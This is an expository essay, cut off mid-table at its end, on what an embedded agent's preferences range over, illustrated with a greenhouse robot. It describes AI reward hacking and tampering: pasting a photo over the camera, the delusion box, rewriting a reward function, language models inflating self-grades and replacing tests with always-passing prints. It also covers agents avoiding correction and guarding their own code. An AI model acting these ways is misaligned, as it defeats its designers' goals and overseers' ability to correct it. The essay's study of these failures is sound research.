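# What an Embedded Agent's Preferences Can Be Defined Over: Observations, World States, Policies and Programs

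## What a preference takes as input, and what changes when the agent is part of the world

A preference is a comparison. Someone who prefers tea to coffee considers tea better. Decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics, starts from such comparisons and works out what an agent with given preferences and beliefs ought to do. In this field, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, such as a person, an organisation or a machine.

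Every preference ranks items of some kind, and textbook problems supply the items, such as holidays, lottery tickets or sums of money. Theorists disagree about what the items should be for an embedded agent, which is an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent might rank its observations, actual states of the world, its own actions, general rules for acting, the results of programs, or propositions. The choice matters in practice because two of these rankings can lead to different actions in the same situation, and because an agent of limited size cannot evaluate all of them.

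### Utility functions and type signatures

Suppose an agent can compare any two options on a finite list, and its preferences never form a cycle (such as preferring B to A, C to B, and A to C). Then we can represent its ranking with numbers, giving higher numbers to the options it prefers. A function that assigns such numbers is a utility function.

If every action had one known result, only the order of the numbers would matter. Under uncertainty, an agent also needs to know how much better or worse each result is, and how likely. *Values*, a reference page on the theory of agents, gives a simple example in which going left leaves the world as it is, and going right leads either to something better or to something worse. An agent that knows only the order of these three results can't decide whether going right is worth the risk.

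The standard rule for combining these quantities is expected utility. The agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the products:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose being dry but burdened with the umbrella has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella is then worth 5 and leaving it 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The choice therefore depends on the relative distances between utilities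 as well as their order. Only the zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic account of how preferences over lotteries determine the distances between outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) works through an example in which someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a complete, circle-free ranking of lotteries fits the expected utility rule exactly when it meets two further conditions. Continuity requires that for any outcome ranked between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good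 as it. Independence requires that a prize offered with the same probability by two lotteries makes no difference to how they compare.

The theorem gives a function from outcomes to real numbers, but its proof assumes the set of outcomes. The proof works equally well whether the outcomes are holidays, camera images or complete descriptions of the universe, so the theorem cannot determine what a preference should be about.

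A convenient way to state what it leaves open is a type signature, a statement of what a function takes as input and what it returns. Programmers write one for each function: a function that counts the letters in a word has the signature text → whole number, and it cannot accept a temperature. Two utility functions can differ in the same way:

U: world states → real numbers

U: observations → real numbers

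Both return a real number. The first takes as input a way the world could be, and the second takes something the agent could observe.

### A robot in a greenhouse

For example, suppose a robot looks after a single greenhouse plant, which it sees through a camera. The robot can either tend the plant, paste a photo of a green plant over the camera, or idle. The plant survives with probability 0.9 if the robot tends it and 0.2 otherwise. Without the photo, the camera shows green if the plant is alive and brown if it is dead. With the photo, it always shows green.

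| Action | Alive, camera green | Dead, camera green | Dead, camera brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tend the plant | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Paste the photo | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Idle | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

If a living plant has utility 1 and a dead one 0, the expected utilities are 0.9 for tending, 0.2 for the photo and 0.2 for idling. This calculation uses a utility function over world states. Other inputs will cause problems in the middle column, where what the robot sees doesn't match the actual state of the world. Only the photo has any probability in that column.

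### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

Much of the theory of rational agents describes something unlike this robot. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold the entire game in his head. To him the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and he looks for the presses with the best result. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. Emmy acts in the real world. She is part of the environment she wants to improve, she is made of the same stuff as the rest of it, and her own choice is one of the facts about it.

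Alexei is a Cartesian agent, an idealized agent that is separate from its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it, through fixed channels. "Cartesian" refers to Descartes, who separated mind from matter. The best-known formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner. AIXI assigns a probability to every computable environment it could be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as dualist, in the sense that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, the rule it uses to turn what it has perceived into actions.

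Emmy is an embedded agent, and so is the greenhouse robot. Three facts about their situation bear on what they can have preferences over.

An embedded agent is smaller than the world, so it cannot contain a full copy of the world, which would have to include the agent itself. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) states formally that the capacity of an embedded automaton cannot exceed the size of its internal state space, which is finite. A robot with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ internal states, so it can tell apart at most 2ⁿ situations, even if the world can be in many more. The robot can therefore never hold the input to a utility function that needs a complete world state.

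The world can also change an embedded agent's sensors and whatever part of the agent does the evaluating. According to *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), the basic condition of embodiment is that an agent's sensors, policy and actuators belong to the state of the environment. Simulated agents usually don't meet this condition, because the programmer keeps their decision rule and senses out of the simulated world's reach. Some cases fall in between, such as an agent that must find some resource to keep its eyesight sharp. The photo over the lens is also a mild case. Demski and Garrabrant describe a more severe one, in which programmers reward AIXI by pressing a button. If AIXI's actions can reach the button, seizing it brings more reward than pleasing the programmers does.

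Finally, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, meaning other agents that run the same program. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether Emmy, if she knows she has an exact duplicate, should act as though her decision controls both bodies. In the greenhouse example, if an identical robot next door has its own plant, "tend" may refer to one event or two. Copies also cause a problem for the formal theory. AIXI's guarantees cover lower semicomputable environments, which are roughly those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI is not lower semicomputable, so the set of worlds that AIXI considers no longer includes the true one.

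Even a careful attempt to separate agent from environment leaves many places to draw the line. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) borrows an example from Niels Bohr, in which a stick may count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The same paper cites a result by Jiang (2019) that an agent's optimal policy can change with the boundary. The boundary matters for preferences because it determines what counts as an observation or an action. If the camera is part of the robot, its image is the robot's observation. If the camera counts as greenhouse equipment instead, the image is part of the world, and the observation is whatever signal reaches the processor.

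The Cartesian picture still has uses, and engineers deliberately design systems around it. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents based on language models as a learned core joined to an engineered runtime by a symbolic interface. This separation makes the agents modular and easier to govern, but somewhat less robust. It is a design decision, however, and the computer that runs both parts is still in the world.

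### World models

An embedded agent cannot contain a complete copy of the world, so it relies on a world model, which is whatever it uses to predict the results of its actions. In *General agents need world models* (2025), Richens, Everitt and Abel proved that an agent that can generalize across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract this model from the agent's policy. Such an agent therefore has a world model even if its designer did not build one in. Better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model.

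A world model's ontology is the set of things and states that it represents. The robot's model might represent soil moisture, whether the plant is alive, and the photo, but not the plant's cells. The robot never directly observes some of what its model represents. For example, it infers that the plant is alive from green pixels. A quantity inferred this way is called a latent variable. Most things that people care about, such as a friend's happiness, are also latent variables.

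This changes what "utility over world states" can mean. According to *Values*, an agent must ultimately specify its values in terms of its world model, which is a greatly reduced and probably lossy picture of the world. The page lists the difficulties that follow. If the model is wrong, it is unclear how good the actual world is by the agent's standards. If the agent learns, its revised model may no longer include the thing it valued. Two agents in the same world will usually have different models, so one cannot simply adopt the other's values. These difficulties all stem from the pointers problem, which is how to specify what a latent variable in the model corresponds to in the world. An agent could avoid them by valuing its observations directly, which the page accepts as consistent but calls a fairly impoverished kind of value.

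### Four kinds of object

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) assumes a boundary between agent and environment and sorts the possible inputs by which side they are on or whether they cross it. The four types are environmental states (E), observations (O), the agent's internal states (I) and actions (A). Four maps connect them, with names adapted from a military model of decision-making. *Observe* gives the probability of each observation in a given environmental state. *Orient* turns an observation into a new internal state, *decide* turns an internal state into an action, and *execute* gives the probability of each next environmental state after the agent acts. A Cartesian world model is the seven-part list (E, O, I, A, observe, orient, execute). It leaves out *decide* because the agent has to work that out.

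At the start of one step in the greenhouse, the plant is wilting and the lens is clear (a state in E), and the robot's memory holds "plant looks dry" (a state in I). The robot decides to tend the plant. *Execute* yields a new state, in which the plant lives with probability 0.9. *Observe* yields a green image, and *orient* updates the memory to "plant looks fine".

A utility function can take any of the four types as its input, and Xu and Hubinger give examples of each:

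| Input | Example agent | What it wants | In the greenhouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental states | Stamp collector | More stamps in the world | The plant alive |
| Observations | Virtual reality bot | To build itself a perfect simulation | A green image |
| Internal states | Happiness bot | To be happy | The belief that the plant is fine |
| Actions | Twitch-bot | To twitch | To have tended, whatever comes of it |

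A utility function can also combine several types of input. For example, a utilitarian who will not lie even for a good end has a utility function over both environmental states and actions. In general, Xu and Hubinger let the input be any combination of the four types, plus the time step, and the agent maximizes the expected sum of its utilities over all time steps. The input can also be one of the maps, so an agent that values its own *decide* map has a preference over policies.

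These labels describe what goes on in the agent, and we can seldom infer them from its behaviour. For example, Alice refuses to enter a perfect simulation. The natural explanation is that she cares about the real world, but she would also refuse if she cared only about her observations and detested the sight of herself climbing into the machine. Xu and Hubinger prefer the first explanation because it is simpler and needs no specially tailored dislikes. Simplicity does not help with a thermostat, because each reading matches exactly one internal state, so describing it as valuing readings is as simple as describing it as valuing internal states.

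They do think that behaviour can exclude a type in extreme cases. If the world is a single switch and the agent always flips it, the agent cannot value states of the switch, because then it would stop at the better one. A commenter objected that an agent indifferent to everything could also flip the switch forever. The reply was that the argument also has to assume that no two histories have equal utility, and with that assumption it seems sound.

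This scheme can represent the photo as part of the environmental state, with *observe* returning green whenever the photo is there. But it can't represent a technician who opens the robot and edits its memory, because in the model the environment affects the internal state only through observations. Xu and Hubinger acknowledge that Cartesian boundaries "are part of the map, not the territory", and they are unsure what an agent would do on discovering this. Their four types are best treated as candidates, because they are defined from a viewpoint that no embedded agent has.

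### Why the input is in dispute

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth asks what kind of thing a goal is and what its inputs are. He observes that the answer depends on the theory one starts from. The coherence theorems, according to which an agent that avoids needless losses behaves like an expected utility maximizer, take "bet outcomes" as the input. AI researchers often use world states, or whole trajectories of them. To Wentworth, human goals seem to be over latent variables in people's models of the world.

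Defining preferences over bet outcomes is supported by a theorem, but the theorem assumes that someone has already specified the bets as part of the environment, and nobody does that for a robot working in a greenhouse. World states fit the ordinary view that what matters is what happens. Trajectories suit people who also care how it came about, for instance whether somebody kept a promise. *Embedded Agency* supports latent variables by arguing that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, such as those that contain tables and chairs, and that this is why a revolution in physics leaves people's values unchanged. That seems right about people, but it also makes the value of a state of affairs depend on a model that may be mistaken, a dependence that a utility function over world states was supposed to avoid.

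We can compare these more practically for an embedded agent by asking what it can do with each, since we cannot decide between them by intuition alone.

An agent can query a preference if it can finish a computation that returns a value or a comparison of two options. The greenhouse robot can query a utility function over camera images because it has the image. It can also query one over "alive", as its model represents it, by computing a probability. But it cannot query one that takes the exact state of every particle in the greenhouse as input.

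An agent optimizes a preference by finding and carrying out the available option that the preference ranks highest. It may be unable to do this even when it can query the preference. If the robot chooses once among three actions, it only has to compare three scores. If it must choose every hour for thirty hours, there are 3³⁰ possible plans, about 206 trillion, and it can score any one of them but can't feasibly score them all. A preference may also rank things that no action can bring about. In Leonard Savage's decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the ranking has to include an "act" that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

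Demski and Garrabrant discuss a further obstacle for an agent that can reason about itself. Suppose the robot knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will tend the plant. A common way to evaluate idling is to take the probability that it idles and the plant lives, and divide by the probability that it idles. Both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined. Alexei doesn't have this problem, because his game gives him a result for every button he might press. An embedded agent has to construct the alternatives to its own action before it can rank them.

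## Choosing between observations and world states

The greenhouse robot always has its latest camera image but no direct access to the plant's state, so the simplest preference to give it is about images. Its utility function could return 1 for a green image and 0 for a brown one. A richer utility function takes the robot's whole history of actions and observations as input. The robot could then value five consecutive days of green images more than five scattered ones.

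Reward is the best-known special case. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, each observation usually includes a number called the reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. The utility function at each step returns the latest reward.

### AIXI's decision rule

AIXI, Hutter's model of a perfect learner, has a preference of this kind. To choose an action, it considers every observation that could follow, then the best action it could take after each of those observations, and so on for a fixed number of steps. It weights each branch by its probability and takes the action with the highest expected total. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, write the rule as three equations, which cover a whole family of agents modelled on AIXI:

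next action = the action a with the highest V(ha)

V(ha) = Σ ρ(o given ha) × V(hao), summed over all observations o

V(h) = w × U(h) + the highest V(ha) over all actions a

Here h is the history so far, ha is that history followed by action a, and hao adds the observation o. The weight w determines how much each future step counts. For AIXI, U(h) is the latest reward, and w is 1 up to some fixed horizon and 0 beyond it.

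The probabilities ρ come from programs. AIXI considers every program that would have produced its past observations in response to its past actions, and it gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ. A 10-bit program gets four times the weight of a 12-bit one, so AIXI favours simple explanations. No computer can finish this sum over all programs, so AIXI is purely theoretical. This difficulty comes from computing its beliefs. Its preference is trivial to evaluate because it only has to read one number, and the same equations work with any other utility function over histories.

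### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, conjectured that whatever we mean by a goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a number the agent receives, called the reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which preferences this "reward hypothesis" holds for in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

If preferences over probability distributions of finite histories satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then every history has a utility. We can then trivially define the reward for each new step as the amount by which that step changes the history's utility. But to compute this reward, the agent may have to remember its entire past, which an agent with limited memory can't do. In practice, designers want a reward that depends only on the latest observation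 and action.

For this, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t before both. The difference in utility between them must then change by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t:

U(t, then A) − U(t, then B) = γ(t) × [U(A) − U(B)]

They proved that a preference meets all five conditions exactly when some reward function r satisfies

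U(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × U(h).

In words, a history is worth the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest.

Some ordinary goals fail the fifth condition. Suppose the gardener wants the robot to tend the plant on either Monday or Tuesday, but not both, and doesn't mind which. Tending on Tuesday is then better than idling if the robot idled on Monday, and worse if it tended on Monday. Monday's action reverses the preference between Tuesday's two options, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do. The gardener can fix this by adding "already tended" to what the robot observes.

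Other goals violate independence. Suppose the robot should maximize the plant's chance of survival while keeping its expected water use under a limit. It then prefers a thrifty plan that meets the limit to a wasteful plan that exceeds it. But if we mix each plan with an even chance of using no water, both mixtures may stay under the limit, and the robot can then prefer the wasteful one if it gives the plant a better chance of survival. Completeness also excludes some goals. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to give up goals whose parts are incomparable or have no common measure.

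Bowling and colleagues also allow the reward to come from a designer's observations instead of the agent's. For example, a gardener could look at the plant and send the robot a number as its reward. This helps if the gardener sees more than the robot. But the preference is still about what somebody observes, and the robot could raise its reward by fooling the gardener.

### What goes wrong in the greenhouse

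A preference over observations suits an agent of limited size, because the agent needs only one stored image to query it. The robot doesn't need to know what a plant is. To compare actions, it also has to make predictions, but only about its own future images, and it soon finds out whether each prediction was right.

Unfortunately, this also means that the plant doesn't matter to it. The two utility functions give these expected scores:

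| Utility 1 for | Tend the plant | Paste the photo | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A green image | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| A living plant | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A robot that values green images pastes the photo. The two scores for the photo differ by 0.8, the probability that the plant is dead while the camera shows green. The robot may correctly predict that the plant will probably die, but pasting the photo is still the right choice by its own preferences, because this prediction doesn't affect the score. Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner in which rats neglected food to stimulate their own brains through an electrode.

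Planning further ahead does not remove the incentive to tamper. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) considers an agent that can always take some action that guarantees the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most r per step on average, with r below 1. If the agent tampers at every step, it always gets the maximum, so no other plan can earn more later, and an honest step loses an average of at least 1 − r immediately. Tampering is therefore better by at least that amount, however much the agent cares about the future. In the greenhouse, where tending earns 0.9, the difference is 0.1.

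### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau studied the same failure in agents as capable as AIXI. They put a device called a delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world. The agent can send the box any program, and the box runs it on the incoming observations and gives the agent the result. They asked which of four agents would use the box. The four have the same beliefs and decision rule and differ only in their utility functions and how they weight the future.

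The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to set its reward to 1. At first it may doubt that there is a box. If it gives the box probability P and expects an average reward r from honest work, using the box is worth at least P. Honest work is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), even assuming it would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore prefer using the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not before. For an agent that earns 0.9 honestly, the threshold is about 0.91, and the agent can become that confident by exploring.

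The goal-seeking agent gets utility only once, when its observations match a goal, and each step of delay halves the value. The box lets it produce those observations directly. If using the box takes three steps and doing the real work takes five, the agent uses the box when it assigns a probability above 1/4 to the box working.

The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each correct prediction of its next observation. It makes the box output a simple sequence, which it can predict without error.

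The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It learns little from a sequence it programmed, so Ring and Orseau expect it to leave the box alone most of the time.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. But they are convincing for the first three agents, because each values something the box can supply. The fourth agent is an exception, but it is of limited use because designers want machines for many purposes other than acquiring knowledge.

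Unlike the other two box users, the reinforcement-learning agent can also keep watching the world, because it only has to overwrite its reward. The other two replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. This difference matters in the second half of Ring and Orseau's analysis, where the environment can overwrite the agent's code. An agent whose reward is already fixed at 1 can lose it only by ceasing to run. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reinforcement-learning agent acts exactly like one that aims only to preserve its own code. By the same logic, a greenhouse robot that had pasted its photo might still guard its power supply.

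### Scoring the inferred state

People often care about things they are not looking at. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight while he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges their well-being from this belief. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs. He proposed that artificial agents evaluate situations in the same way, in two steps.

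First, the agent infers a model of its environment from its history. It chooses the model q for which P(history given q) × prior(q) is highest, where shorter models have higher priors. Then it uses this model to infer the hidden states and averages their utilities:

U(h) = Σ P(z given h and q) × u(h, z), summed over all sequences of hidden states z

Suppose the greenhouse robot has learned the correct model, pastes the photo and sees green. It would have seen green whether the plant was alive or dead, so its probability that the plant is alive stays at 0.2. The score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. If it had idled and seen the same green image, it could have been certain that the plant was alive, and the score would have been 1. The function can score these cases differently because the history includes the robot's action as well as the image. Before the robot acts, the expected scores are the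 same as with utility over world states.

The robot can still query this function, because it computes the score from its own history and model. The result is consistent with Ring and Orseau's, since their agents get utility from observations alone.

Hibbard's second example shows when such an agent has a positive reason to keep its sensors working. A hidden variable is true or false and is redrawn at random every four steps. The agent gets utility 1 whenever its last action matches the variable. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it can only guess and averages 0.5.

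The greenhouse robot has no such reason in a single choice, where the photo ranks equally with idling. The photo would do harm only if the robot needed the camera later, for instance to decide when to water. Hibbard acknowledges a similar limit, that in a deterministic environment an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything.

Hibbard's approach also requires the designer to describe the valued thing in advance, in terms that will match something in a model the agent hasn't learned yet. He supports the approach with examples but gives no general proof. The model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* illustrates this with a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, a more basic failure than wireheading.

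In principle, a function over full histories can avoid the photo problem without inferring any state. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, a designer can reward the agent only as long as it follows that policy. But a designer who already knew the policy could install it directly and wouldn't need the reward.

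### Scoring plans by the present function

The robot has another way to get a high score, and inferring the state does not prevent it. Its utility function is a program stored in its own memory, which is part of the world. Suppose a fourth action lets the robot rewrite this program to return 1 for everything. Rewriting leaves the plant untended, so the plant survives with probability 0.2.

If the robot predicts the score it will receive later, rewriting is worth 1.0. If it predicts what will happen to the plant and scores that with its current reward function, rewriting is worth 0.2. Let Rₜ be the reward function installed at time t and Sₜ the state at that time. A standard agent planning at time k maximizes the expected sum of Rₜ(Sₜ) over future steps, while the repaired agent maximizes the expected sum of Rₖ(Sₜ). Everitt and colleagues trace this repair to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs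 that can rewrite themselves. Daniel Dewey discussed it in 2011 and called agents that apply a utility function to histories "observation-utility maximizers".

Demski, in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, describes the temptation to hack whatever supplies the reward as the "easy problem of wireheading", which the present function solves. But an agent with only this repair might still play a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera, if its function takes camera images as input. The designer has to choose both the input and the version of the function that scores it:

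| What the function scores | Function installed later | Present function |
|---|---|---|
| The camera image | Photo 1.0, rewriting 1.0 | Photo 1.0, rewriting 0.2 |
| The inferred state of the plant | Photo 0.2, rewriting 1.0 | Photo 0.2, rewriting 0.2 |

Tending is worth 0.9 in all four cases, so the robot tends the plant only if it scores the inferred state with its current function.

Hibbard proved that an agent that evaluates its future in this way, and changes itself only for a strict improvement, will never replace its utility function. His proof assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program. This assumption fails for an embedded agent. The robot may not want to change its utility function, but a technician or a power surge still can. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a related 2016 result by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, who compared three designs.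 They found that self-modification is harmless if the agent evaluates the future with its current utility function, but dangerous if it uses its future one. An agent that ignores the possibility of self-modification is indifferent to it, and so might modify itself.

However, using the current reward function can make an agent resist correction. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares.

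- A standard agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.
- An agent that uses its present function, and expects its later actions to follow whatever function it has then, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses its present function, but plans as if that function would also govern its later actions, has no reason to avoid the user. It receives the correction and collects diamonds.

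The third agent seems best here, but it does nothing to protect a good reward function from accidental damage. Its indifference also depends on the assumptions that the reward function does not itself affect the state of the world and that rewards depend only on that state. The first assumption fails if, for example, other people can read the robot's reward function and use it to decide whether to cooperate with the robot.

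### Exploiting errors in the evaluator

After both repairs, the robot still looks for the plan with the highest score, which may be one that its evaluator overrates. Suppose its model treats green leaves as evidence of life and doesn't represent dye. The robot might then estimate that dyeing the leaves has a 0.95 chance of producing a living plant, when the true chance is 0.2. If it compares only three actions, it never considers this plan, but if it searches through thousands, it may find the plan and prefer it to tending. Even if such errors are rare, a more thorough search is more likely to find one.

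Everitt and colleagues accept that this can happen when a reward function takes an agent's beliefs as its input, as in Hibbard's proposal. The agent may reach belief states that the function decodes incorrectly. For example, one model might store 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for one model would encourage the opposite behaviour when paired with the other.

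A designer could try training the evaluator on examples. Demski considers a classifier that learns to recognize bridge-building from labelled cases, including fakes with negative labels. The designer can't think of every fake in advance, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays the same. A classifier that examines the agent's model of the world instead of its camera images should do better, because it can reject an unfamiliar fake for containing no bridge. But it could also learn that "bridge" means whatever people labelled as a bridge, which fits the training data at least as well. More negative examples can't rule this out, because that would require labelling the same case both ways. If the evaluator instead estimates how much a person likes a plan, the agent may be able to manipulate the person, a problem Demski calls the "hard problem of wireheading".

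This argument applies to agents that search for whatever their evaluator scores highest. Training a model on a reward need not produce such an agent. The reward changes how the model behaves, but the trained model may have no preference about reward.

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 show that training can at least produce tampering when tampering is easy. Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in runs of 500 rounds on classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and summarizing news. They compared training with an external reward, with the same reward plus a self-assigned grade that didn't count, and with the self-assigned grade as the reward. When Llama's own grade was its reward for summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 under the external reward. Grades for summaries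 exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they counted and 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the gap was ordinary overconfidence. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 when grades counted. In the coding experiments of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers gave a model write access to the tests that determined its reward, and it replaced them with print statements that always passed. They chose this setup to make tampering easy to study and don't consider it typical. Tampering was much rarer in a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to game. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), these models rewrote their own reward functions in under 1% of cases in new environments, and further training did not eliminate the behaviour,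 but it is unclear whether this would happen under natural conditions. Even a low rate could matter for agents that improve their own code, because, as *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains, later versions inherit the changes. These results don't settle whether a model prefers reward or has just acquired a habit that reward strengthened.

### Rewards that the agent cannot see

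Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, takes a position between observations and world states. Her agents can care about things they don't perceive, provided some experiment could give them information about those things. She gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to prevent malaria in Africa. Alice may never see the result, but somebody could measure it.

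Kosoy first shows why a reward over arbitrary world states can be impossible to learn. In the example, the world has a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. One of the agent's two actions always leads to the good state and the other to the bad one. The agent doesn't know which is which, and it can never find out because it always receives the same observation. If it considers both possibilities equally likely, it can expect only 1/2 per step, while an agent that knew the answer would get 1 at every step after the first.

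Kosoy's solution is to define rewards over what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state gives the probability of each observation after every possible sequence of actions and observations. Two situations that no experiment could distinguish are the same instrumental state, so they must receive the same reward. The reward must also vary continuously. Finally, it must respect mixtures, so that an even mixture of two instrumental states is worth the average of the two, because no experiment can distinguish the mixture from a coin toss between them. Kosoy proved that for every such reward function, the agent can run an experiment that is certain to end and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the time the experiment began.

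Such an experiment may set back the agent's goals. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants paperclips and can make them inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to look inside, but doing so sets off machinery that ruins whatever is there. The agent should therefore look occasionally while it learns to use the levers, and then leave the shutter closed and value paperclips it can't see.

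In the greenhouse, this approach's answer depends on whether the photo can be removed. If the robot can remove it and look, a living plant behind the photo and a dead one are different instrumental states, so the robot can value only the living plant, and the photo scores 0.2. If the photo is permanent and the robot has no other way to check on the plant, the two cases will always look the same to the robot and must have equal rewards. Hibbard's function could still score them differently, because the robot's model represents the plant, but the robot could never discover that its model was wrong about the plant.

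An agent's own destruction raises a similar problem, because a destroyed agent can't run experiments. Kosoy notes that her definition does not seem to allow for a bodyguard robot that sacrifices itself to save its client. An embedded agent can face the choice of whether to sacrifice itself, and it seems reasonable for the robot to care about what happens after it is destroyed.

Later work studies how agents can learn when they only sometimes see their rewards. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues consider agents in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* that may, for example, have to ask a human for the reward. A common way to encourage exploration is optimism, or treating unfamiliar options as good until experience shows otherwise. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) point out in *Beyond Optimism* that this can fail when rewards are unobservable, because the agent may settle on a poor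 option without ever resolving its uncertainty.

Kosoy also considers reward functions that take both the instrumental state and the agent's history as input. These can express more, but for any policy and any prior beliefs, it is easy to construct one that makes the policy optimal, so they exclude almost nothing. She therefore thinks rewards that depend on the state alone are a better model of goal-directed behaviour.

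## Valuing actions and policies

A designer can also define the preference over the robot's actions, leaving out both the camera image and the plant. The simplest such utility function returns 1 for "tend" and 0 for the other two actions. The robot can evaluate it without a camera, a memory or any concept of a plant. The robot never pastes the photo, because pasting scores 0 whatever the camera shows afterwards.

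As long as tending works, this robot makes the same choice as one that values a living plant. But suppose salt gets into the water tank, so that a tended plant survives with probability 0.1, while an untended one still survives with probability 0.2:

| Utility 1 for | Tend, clean water | Idle, clean water | Tend, salty water | Idle, salty water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action "tend" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
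| A living plant | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A robot that values the plant and knows about the salt stops watering, while the robot that values tending carries on and would do so even after the plant had died. Its designer relied on the fact that tending helps plants, but the robot's preference doesn't include that fact, so the robot keeps tending even if it learns that tending no longer helps.

The designer could rank whole rules instead of single actions. If the robot's memory can hold either "clean water" or "salty water", and the robot has three actions, there are 3² = 9 possible rules. The designer can give the highest utility to "tend if clean, idle if salty". This accounts for salt, but not for greenfly unless the designer thought of that too.

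Another robot might also choose among the nine rules, but value only the plant. It would arrive at the same rule as a means of keeping the plant alive, and would switch rules if it learned that another one worked better. These three designs are easy to confuse because all of them can produce a robot that tends:

U: actions → real numbers, choosing an action

U: rules → real numbers, choosing a rule

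U: world states → real numbers, choosing a rule

### Structural agents

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* covers all three. Xu and Hubinger call their four kinds of object "consequential" types, and call the four maps between them "structural" types. The robot's rule is its *decide* map, from internal states (I) to actions (A). An agent that values its own rule and chooses among rules picks

decide* = the map from I to A with the highest U(C + decide)

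where C is the seven-part world model and C + decide is the same list with the agent's rule added. The agent then does whatever decide* outputs for its current internal state. It could in principle value *observe*, *orient* or *execute* instead, but in this model it controls only *decide*, so every option would get the same score.

What an agent values and what it chooses among can vary separately, which gives four combinations:

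| | Values objects, such as world states | Values maps, such as its own rule |
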